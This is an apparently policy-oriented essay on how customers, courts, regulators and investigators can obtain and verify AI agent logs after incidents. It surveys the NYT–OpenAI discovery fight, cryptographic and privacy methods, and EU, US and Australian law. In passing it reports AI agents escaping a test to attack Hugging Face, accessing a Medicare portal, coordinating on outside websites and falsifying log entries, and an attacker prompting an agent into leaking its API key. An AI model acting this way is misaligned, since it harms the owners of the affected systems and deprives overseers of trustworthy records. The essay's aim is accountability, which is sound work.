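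The objection also applies to only part of the trace. The tool call that opened 31 files contains no reasoning, so the vendor could withhold every chain of thought and still disclose every file the agent opened. Without the reasoning, the payroll company would lose some useful leads, so its expert should be able to read it on the vendor's premises, but she doesn't need a copy.

### Examiners are targets too

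Anyone who receives sensitive records becomes worth attacking. In August 2026 METR described two attacks on its own systems earlier that year.

In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal rented cloud computer, behind a web app meant to require a Google login. A fault in the app, which AI had written, silently disabled the login and left the computer open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key for about $600,000 worth of model use, which the models' developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its normal work uses models heavily. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

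In early May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to advanced models. They used agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. A bug in the viewer could have given outsiders unpublished test data. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had mistakenly put some sensitive model data in it. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug.

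METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. An outside security firm, Calif, checked its findings on the March attack. In May the attackers had probed the faulty page in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered the bug. Even if they had, METR thinks it highly unlikely that they would have found and downloaded the sensitive transcripts without triggering an error message. This is good evidence, but like any organisation's account of its own incident, it depends on logs that readers can't see.

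METR's experience with the misplaced data is a reason to make fewer copies and control them more tightly, but it doesn't justify refusing access. A developer could fairly cite it as a reason not to let copies leave its offices, since every copy adds risk. If five organisations each held a copy and each had an independent 3% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14%. But developers suffer break-ins too, as OpenAI did from its own agents in July.

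### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A court weighed these interests in a US copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and its case later merged with others. The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's conversations with users, partly to see how it used their articles. OpenAI opposed an order to preserve the conversations, arguing that the order was disproportionate and conflicted with its retention policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

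On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on. District Judge Sidney Stein, who reviews her decisions, upheld the order. It came almost 17 months after the lawsuit began and could not bring back anything OpenAI had already deleted.

OpenAI and the newspapers then disagreed over which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The newspapers had asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's proposal of a 20 million sample. OpenAI then wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, suggests that OpenAI had probably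 assumed it could control what the logs would reveal.

For incident investigations, the most useful part of the ruling is that OpenAI could not choose the relevant records by running its own search. A vendor that searches for "agent-01" and discloses only the matches is making that same choice.

Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The safeguards he cited were the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and how they may use it. He also thought the users had a weaker privacy interest than people recorded by a wiretap, because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. That reasoning would not apply well to the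 payroll company's employees, who never chose to give the vendor anything.

OpenAI's page on the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, accuses the newspaper of invading users' privacy. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls both the protective order and the removal of identifying details "nonsense", because a little work can connect much of almost any large anonymised dataset back to individuals. It is right about removing identifying details, since people tell ChatGPT about their jobs, illnesses and families, and these can identify them even without their names. The protective order addresses a different risk by forbidding a lawyer who recognises somebody from using or publishing what she learned, though this depends on her obeying the order and keeping her computer secure. By December 2025, as OpenAI (2025) told the court, Wang had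 also ordered it to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action, so more people would hold copies.

OpenAI first produced the sample that month with more than 19 billion redactions, made with an AI tool. Wang put the number of conversations at about 15.4 million, or an average of over 1,200 redactions in each. At a hearing on 15 January, she called this "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work and redact less heavily (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs.

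In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for hiding evidence, as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. The filing, The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), contains several allegations that bear on access to records:

- The second version of the sample arrived a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, and still hid newspapers' names and web addresses, which their experts needed to search for.
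- OpenAI deleted over a million of the chosen conversations and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The newspapers put the total at 10% of the sample, although these two figures guarantee only about 8.7%.
- OpenAI compressed tens of billions of older conversations, so that they still existed but nobody could search them.
- It destroyed nearly all its logs of API use, the kind that a vendor renting OpenAI's model would generate.

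These are one side's claims, and OpenAI has disputed the newspapers' account of its datasets and of what it could search. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the filing, because the confidential testimony it quotes is redacted in the public copy. A protective order lets the other side in a lawsuit examine the evidence without making it public.

The newspapers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations at trial. The same remedy would be sensible in an incident case, because it would stop a vendor that had damaged a sample from using it to prove that the damage was small. The case was still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment (a decision without a trial) on 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

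### Showing an examiner less

Several methods let an examiner check a claim without receiving the whole log. They differ in what she learns and whom she still has to trust.

| Method | What the examiner learns | Whom or what she must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reading on site | Everything in the traces she is shown | The vendor's choice of traces |
| Redaction with an agreed description | Everything except the marked passages, and roughly what those contain | Whoever saw the original and agreed the description |
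| Neutral custodian | Whatever the custodian releases or reports | The custodian's honesty and security, and the vendor's deposit |
| Queries in a sealed environment | Answers to her own questions | That all the data is there and the operator doesn't interfere |
| Selected entries with proofs | What those entries contain, and that they belong to the log | The vendor's choice of entries |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a stated result is correct for the whole log | The counting program and the proof software |

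Reading the records on site gives an examiner the most detail, but she can't go back to them when a new question occurs to her after she leaves. Wijk and colleagues ran some experiments on the smaller set of traces during their early visits and could not repeat them on the full set during their last visit, so some of their evidence may omit relevant events.

Their report also shows redaction done well. OpenAI considered part of the name of one of the most important agents on the message board secret, so the report calls it "PHASEONE[big]". Where that agent told another how much budget it had left, the report replaces the figure with "[large budget]". Readers can still tell that the agent could keep working for much longer than its predecessor, which explains why it took over. The investigators had seen the originals and agreed on the wording with OpenAI. In the New York Times case, by contrast,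 software hid the newspapers' names from people whose task was to look for them.

A neutral custodian, such as an accounting firm, can hold a copy of the log so that it is still available after the vendor's retention period ends. The custodian doesn't need to be able to read the log, because the vendor can encrypt it and split the key into three shares, so that any two recover the key and one alone reveals nothing. If the vendor, the payroll company and an arbitrator each hold a share, the payroll company and the arbitrator can open the log even if the vendor objects. A thief who broke into the accounting firm would get only unreadable data. However, the vendor has to start depositing copies before an incident, and the custodian can't tell whether they are complete.

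In a sealed environment, the examiner runs her own searches on the vendor's machines but takes away only the results. In 2024, OpenAI gave the newspapers' experts such an environment for its training data. According to The New York Times, the experts faced nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down running searches. That November, OpenAI's engineers erased all the experts' programs and results on one of the machines. OpenAI also resisted producing a set of 78 million conversations for months, then said in May 2026 that the set had been available in the environment since April 2025. An examiner who uses a sealed environment therefore needs an inventory of the data in it and her own copy of her programs.

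Removing identifying details from data before someone examines it can take little staff time. OpenAI's witness estimated that doing so for 20 million conversations would take one engineer three to four weeks at 20% capacity, or three to four working days of labour. The estimate excludes computing costs, which the public filing omits.

### Proving a count without showing the log

Suppose the vendor's March log has 65,536 entries of all kinds, and the payroll company received the log's Merkle root at the end of the month. The vendor discloses 200 entries, each recording the opening of a different employee's file, with a proof for each that it is in the log. Each proof contains 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, so the 200 proofs total about 100 kilobytes.

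The proofs show that the 200 entries are genuine, but any of the other 65,336 could record the opening of another file. The vendor has therefore proved only that the agent opened at least 200 files, a number it has no reason to exaggerate.

The proofs can also reveal more than the vendor intended, because each one includes the hash of a neighbouring entry. If that entry contains only a known account name, one of 10,000 file numbers and a time within a known day, there are 864 million possibilities (10,000 × 86,400 seconds). An ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and find the one that matches. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it.

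A zero-knowledge proof can cover the entries the expert doesn't see. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For the payroll log, it would work like this:

1. The vendor gives the payroll company the log's root in March, before anyone has a reason to alter the log.
2. Both sides agree on a program that reads every entry, keeps the file openings by agent-01, removes duplicate file numbers and counts what is left.
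3. The vendor runs the program on the whole log, using software that also produces a proof that it ran correctly.
4. The expert checks the proof against the root and the agreed program. If it passes, 200 is the right count for that log.

She learns the total but nothing about any employee. Creating the proof takes far more computing than doing the count, but checking the proof is quick. The cryptocurrency Zcash has used this technique since 2016 to show that a payment is valid while hiding the sender, the recipient and the amount.

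The payroll company has little need for this, because it is entitled to know which of its own files the agent opened and may have the file server's log. The method is more useful for proving a total across all the vendor's customers, because no customer should see the others' entries. But if the log contains false entries, the proof will confirm a wrong count.

### Why a blurred count fails the employee

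Exact totals can reveal facts about individuals. Suppose a query in a sealed environment shows that the agent opened 200 files, and the same query without employee 4471 shows 199. Anyone who sees both answers knows that the agent opened her file, even though each query covered thousands of people.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer, so that the result would look much the same with or without any one person's data. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. For every set S of possible answers, the method must satisfy:

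```
P(answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from D′ is in S)
```

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. Because one employee's file changes the count by at most one, the distribution's scale is 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the scale is 10 and the noise stays within 30 of zero 95% of the time. The vendor might then publish 188 or 221 instead of 200.

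That is accurate enough for the public to learn that the agent opened about 200 files and not 900. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to publish results of the 2020 census, from which readers mostly want totals. But an employee wants to know whether the agent opened her own file, and the noise hides that. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance it did. With ε at 0.1, the published figure can raise the odds by a factor of at most 1.105 (e^0.1), even for someone who already knows which of the other files the agent opened. Her 2% would rise to at most about 2.2%.

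The noise also makes the vendor's count harder to check. Finding a 201st file would disprove an exact claim of 200, but not a claim with noise added. A dishonest vendor could understate the count by 20 and blame the noise, unless an examiner checked how the software had generated it.

The employee needs an exact answer about one file, which the vendor can give her without publishing the list. The vendor sorts the numbers of the 200 opened files, builds a Merkle tree over the sorted list and gives the payroll company the root. If employee 4471 asks about her file, the vendor shows that 4458 and 4502 are next to each other on the list, so 4471 can't be on it. The two proofs need at most eight hashes each, or 512 bytes in all. She learns two other file numbers but not whose files they are.

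A dishonest vendor could put 4471 out of order on the list, or leave it off. An auditor who sees the full list and the log can rule out both for every employee at once, and so can a zero-knowledge proof. But if the agent opened her file and its software never logged it, she would still receive the same proof.

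## Who can demand the records by law or contract

A vendor may refuse to prove anything, even if it could prove its count without showing its log. Employee 4471, the payroll company and the regulator then need a right that a court or an authority will enforce. Many such rights exist, but most entitle the holder only to a notice or a summary, and fewer give access to the traces.

### Customers

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on its behalf. The payroll company handles files for its client firms, so the clients are normally the controllers, the payroll company is their processor, and the vendor is a further processor below it. Article 28 requires a contract at each step. The processor must provide all the information needed to show that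 it meets its duties under that article, and must allow audits and inspections by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints. The payroll company must pass the same duties on to the vendor, and the vendor must pass them on to any developer whose model it rents.

The Article 28 audit right doesn't depend on an incident, but it covers only personal data that the vendor processes for that customer, not other customers' data. An auditor has a good argument for seeing the tool calls and results from March, because they show whether the vendor used the files only as instructed. But Article 28 doesn't mention logs or chains of thought, so a reluctant vendor can offer a certificate and argue that it is enough.

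Financial firms have a stronger right under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, its auditor and its supervisor unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit, and to copy relevant documents on site. No other contract term may limit these rights. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the firm and the provider can agree on another form of assurance. For less important services, DORA still requires the provider to help after an incident, either free or at a price fixed beforehand. A bank could therefore insist on inspecting the vendor's logs for an agent that approves payments, but probably not for one that drafts newsletters.

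Outside these rules, a customer has whatever it negotiated. Many technology vendors offer a yearly auditor's report, such as a SOC 2 report, in place of an inspection. A SOC 2 report covers a company's controls over a period. It might establish that the vendor normally logs tool calls, but it wouldn't show which files agent-01 opened. A more useful clause for the payroll company would oblige the vendor to:

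- keep every tool call and its full result for at least a year
- stop all deletion within a day of hearing about a suspected incident
- let the payroll company's expert run her own searches and report her count to the client firms
- obtain the same terms from any developer whose model it rents

A small customer may not have the bargaining power to get all this. It could sensibly start with the duty to stop deletion, which puts little burden on the vendor.

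### People and organisations without a contract

Once the vendor learns of a personal data breach, the GDPR requires it to tell the payroll company without undue delay, and the payroll company must tell its client firms. Each firm then has 72 hours to inform the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the firm must also tell the employees. The notice to the authority gives the approximate number of people and records affected, where possible. The notice to employees describes what happened, the likely consequences and the firm's response, but neither notice has to include the log.

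Regulators commonly treat it as a breach when an employee looks up files out of curiosity, even if her login worked. The vendor would therefore have a weak defence if it denied a breach on the grounds that its permission check allowed the Khan search.

Breach laws protect people whose data has been exposed, not every organisation whose system an agent has entered. The Australian Medicare portal held statistics, so such a law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the June access. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law.

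An employee can also ask her employer for her own data under Article 15 of the GDPR, and the employer normally has a month to answer. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request from an employee of a Finnish bank, Pankki S, who was also a customer and wanted to know who had looked up his customer data. The court held that he could learn the dates and purposes of the look-ups, but not his colleagues' names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. An agent has no such privacy to protect, so employee 4471 has a good argument for learning that agent-01 opened her file, and when, though she has no right to the other 199 names.

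A lawsuit can force a company to hand over the traces themselves. In US federal courts, each side must produce relevant data that the other requests, as long as the burden is proportionate. The newspapers suing OpenAI obtained 20 million conversations this way. Each side can also subpoena companies outside the case. But the claimant first needs a plausible legal claim and somebody to sue. The pension provider whose website the payroll agent searched has only a cloud company's address in its log. It could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge for an early subpoena that makes the cloud company identify its customer. English courts can compel similar disclosure with a Norwich Pharmacal order.

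The duty to preserve evidence usually begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so an affected party should write to the developer at once. If the developer then loses data it should have kept, a US federal judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell a jury to assume the lost data was unfavourable to the developer only if the developer meant to deprive the other side of it.

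The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help some individuals, because it covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The directive compensates injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted private data, so it usually wouldn't apply if an agent only read an employee's salary.

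### Authorities in the European Union

Data protection authorities hold the broadest power in force today. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them order a controller or processor to hand over any information they need, including personal data, and to open its premises and equipment for inspection. An authority investigating the payroll incident could ask for every trace, at all the vendor's customers in its jurisdiction, in which an agent opened employees' files. It could not use this power to investigate an attack on a server that held no personal data.

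The EU AI Act's logging rules apply mainly to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must record events automatically. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the provider must give an authority access to them on a reasoned request. The provider must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes until it has informed the authority.

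These duties are of little use yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Incident reports under these rules concern only high-risk systems, so in practice they are probably delayed too. An agent that corrects tax codes may never count as high-risk, because it doesn't decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss.

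The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, are already in force, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can request documents and other information, evaluate a model through technical access, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets a deadline of five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft of the code called for a chain of events and a root cause analysis, but that the EU had not explained what information the analysis should use. A developer can write a persuasive account of the chain of events without attaching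 any traces.

The Commission could in principle request traces, but only to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. Its requests also might not cover unreleased models, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI had not released the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so it could rely on that exemption. The Commission could answer that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the closed test became such a test when the agents escaped. It could also point to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the attack and was already on sale.

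### California, New York and Illinois

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, so one truthful paragraph could be enough.

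The definition is also narrow. Most of it concerns events that injure someone or cause a catastrophe, which rules out the payroll incident. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack may meet these conditions, though a developer's lawyers could dispute nearly every one.

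New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 article on Mondaq. The office that receives its reports will hear about incidents sooner than California's, but it will still receive only a summary.

An annual audit checks whether a developer follows its published safety plan, not the scope of a particular incident, and the auditor may never open the traces from that incident. California's act doesn't require even this kind of outside audit.

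In all three states, officials can most reliably get the traces through an older law that lets the attorney general subpoena records when investigating unfair or deceptive business practices. In Illinois, this law is the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act. A vendor that told customers "200" when its log showed 900 would give an attorney general reason to issue such a subpoena. Illinois also requires companies that must notify more than 500 residents of a breach to report it to the attorney general, including the number affected. That would cover many incidents far short of a catastrophe, but only those involving certain kinds of data. California has gone further and sued OpenAI, which gives the state's lawyers the ordinary disclosure rights of a party in court.

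### The FTC, Congress and the White House accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has the strongest tool in use at federal level. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported for Axios in *Scoop*. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the FTC wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and plans to send demands to other organisations later. The demands can also compel the companies to testify to the FTC. CBS says this testimony could be before Congress, which seems to be a mistake. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

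The FTC could obtain traces if they bear on whether the companies misled or harmed consumers. But it generally has to keep what it collects confidential, so Hugging Face and the public may learn nothing unless the FTC brings a case.

Congress can publish what it receives, but so far it has mostly sent letters. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, asked OpenAI to answer 16 questions and hand over records by 1 October (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). He complained, among other things, that the outside investigators could not query the main model (MeriTalk, *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, 2026). In a letter the same day, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI first knew that its agents were using other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this.

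Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. House members had already given OpenAI a deadline of 24 August to hand over internal incident logs, and it provided only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI faced no penalty because a letter isn't legally binding. A committee can follow up with a subpoena, but enforcing one against a company that resists can take many months.

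Congressional subpoenas are more likely from January. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They have promised to investigate AI companies. Hawley, a Republican, will lose his chair, so someone else will decide whether to continue his inquiry. House members have also formed an AI caucus that plans to assess the causes of incidents quickly. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so it will depend on its members' contacts.

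President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so neither a customer nor Hugging Face could use it to demand traces, though an auditor might see them if the company agrees.

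### The Australian inquiry

Australia has moved faster since learning of the Medicare access. A parliamentary committee asked the government in early advice on 12 October to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting. He also accepted that OpenAI should have contacted officials directly instead of writing to a public email address, according to Cumhuriyet, citing a Guardian story.

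On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by officials. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the one on reporting, in which officials asked the government only to "consider" a mandatory scheme with deadlines. The government went further in its announcement, promising mandatory standards and a regulator with the power to impose penalties. It didn't release the review's findings, so Australians don't know what officials established about the incident.

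The committee's final report then made 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that they include evaluators with "employee-like access", deadlines for incident reports and what the committee calls limited-use protection. Under this protection, regulators could not punish a company using information it had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and penalise it for what they found. This is a good answer to the worry that companies will say less if every disclosure can be used against them, but none of the recommendations is law yet.

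A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem in the Medicare case. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI did not detect the access until August. A deadline that runs from discovery would therefore not have started until at least 44 of the 84 days before the notice had passed. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Bills before Congress

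The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the US Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. Two House members introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

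The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on audits and incident reporting. If it passed in that form, its federal rules would have to be strong enough to replace the duties states could no longer add. One of its two main sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline in November of a version that would keep stricter state laws. Lau and colleagues report that her version would also expand incident reporting, but that her Republican co-author had not agreed to it.

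Other proposals rely on auditors. A July bill would have the Commerce Department accredit the auditors of the most powerful models (Reuters, 2026). An earlier draft would make large developers hire a licensed verification organisation to check that they comply with transparency rules, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Like the states' periodic audits, these checks would help establish the scope of an incident only if the auditor could return afterwards and search the traces.

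Senator Maria Cantwell's framework comes closer to what an examiner needs. It would require developers to give qualified auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Cantwell may chair the committee responsible for such a law from January, but she has published a plan, not a bill. The American AI Security Act would instead have the National Security Agency examine models before release (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Those examinations could prevent some incidents but wouldn't produce a record of what an agent did during one.

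### An accident board for AI agents

With a permanent investigating body, outsiders would not have to negotiate access after every incident. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates air accidents. The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, enter the site, and take and test the wreckage. It determines the probable cause and makes recommendations, but it can't fine anyone or write safety rules. US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, although claimants can use its investigators' factual findings.

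The NTSB needs help from the companies it investigates, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. It makes the airline, the manufacturer and others "parties" to the investigation. Their technical staff help collect and examine evidence under the NTSB's investigator in charge. The NTSB excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants. Parties may not release information without the NTSB's approval. They can propose findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis.

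The outsiders who worked at OpenAI in August did so on OpenAI's terms. Under NTSB-style rules, OpenAI's engineers would still have explained their systems, but the investigators would have decided what to examine. Hugging Face would probably have been a party too, and could have compared its server logs directly with OpenAI's traces. However, such rules still let a manufacturer's experts steer investigators who know less than they do, and give victims no representation.

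Whether such a board could establish the scope of an agent's actions depends on several things that air investigators can take for granted.

| What the board needs | After an air accident | After an agent incident |
|---|---|---|
| To hear about it | A crash is hard to hide, and operators must notify the NTSB immediately | The developer may not notice for weeks, and the affected party may never notice |
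| A surviving record | Airliners must carry crash-resistant recorders | Logging varies by product, and some customers pay for no retention |
| An untouched record | The aircraft does not edit its recorder | Agents can falsify entries, as some at OpenAI did |
| A defined event | Usually one place and a few minutes | Many systems over months, with new ones still turning up |
| Somebody to act on its advice | The Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft | No US agency has an equivalent power over AI models |

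Subpoena power would not be enough on its own. A law that created the board would also have to require reporting and logging, and a regulator would have to act on the board's recommendations. A small public agency would probably have too few staff to read the records, so it would need AI models to read them, and those models make mistakes. It would also need permission to run its searches on the developer's computers.

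Investigators can use sensitive records without making them fully public, which weakens the secrecy objection. In air accident investigations, the NTSB can't by law publish the audio from a cockpit voice recorder, but it can release the relevant parts of a transcript. An AI board could treat chains of thought the same way.

The United States has tried something similar for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2022, included officials and industry experts but could not issue subpoenas. One of its reviews covered a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service by hackers linked to China. Microsoft published a likely cause in September 2023 and told the board in November that this explanation was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Persistent outsiders without legal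 powers can therefore get a company to correct its public account if the company cooperates and they can keep asking for months.

The board was politically vulnerable. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed putting it into law, but Congress did not enact the proposal, and the department dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Four Democratic senators later asked for the board's return, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

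A bill of 18 November 2026, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board by statute, which would make it harder to abolish. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would have no enforcement power, would not assign liability and would need a majority vote to open a review. The NTSB also lacks enforcement power and does not assign liability, but it must investigate civil aircraft accidents. Requiring a vote could let a divided board avoid an awkward case. The bill also sets rules on access to information. Unless they let the board compel a developer to produce its traces, the board will be little better placed than its predecessor.

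### Voluntary access or compulsion

Voluntary access is quick and can be extensive. Few statutes would have given investigators as much access as quickly as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, told a House hearing on 2 December that a regulation can take two or three years to develop, by which time the technology will probably look entirely different. He wanted to know where existing laws fall short before adding new ones (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

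But a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily, or never offer it. Representative Greg Casar objected that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release, according to Mother Jones. Existing laws also have gaps. Johnson notes that the main US anti-hacking statute requires intent for criminal liability, and in many of the 2026 cases no human asked an agent to break in. Burlison's point about speed is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to oppose a duty to keep logs, which would make sense for almost any kind of agent.

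In August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued for compulsory access to records on the grounds that the public knew about the break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have found them otherwise. Within weeks, outside researchers weakened this argument by discovering the wiki posts and the attempts on government websites without OpenAI's help. But they could find only what agents had left in public, so the argument still holds for anything that happened inside a customer's systems.

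Opponents of compulsion reply that companies under legal threat would disclose the minimum, send lawyers instead of engineers, and keep fewer records. But voluntary requests can also produce incomplete disclosure, as when House members asked for OpenAI's logs and got only some of them. A retention duty addresses the concern about companies keeping fewer records, and limited-use protection gives engineers less reason to stay silent. The NTSB's practice suggests that compulsion and cooperation can coexist, since the parties to its investigations take part willingly while knowing that it could subpoena them.

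OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting in Australia, so the harder disagreement is likely to be over the evidence behind the report. If a law required only a summary within 15 days, the payroll company would get the figure of 200 sooner but would be no better able to check it.
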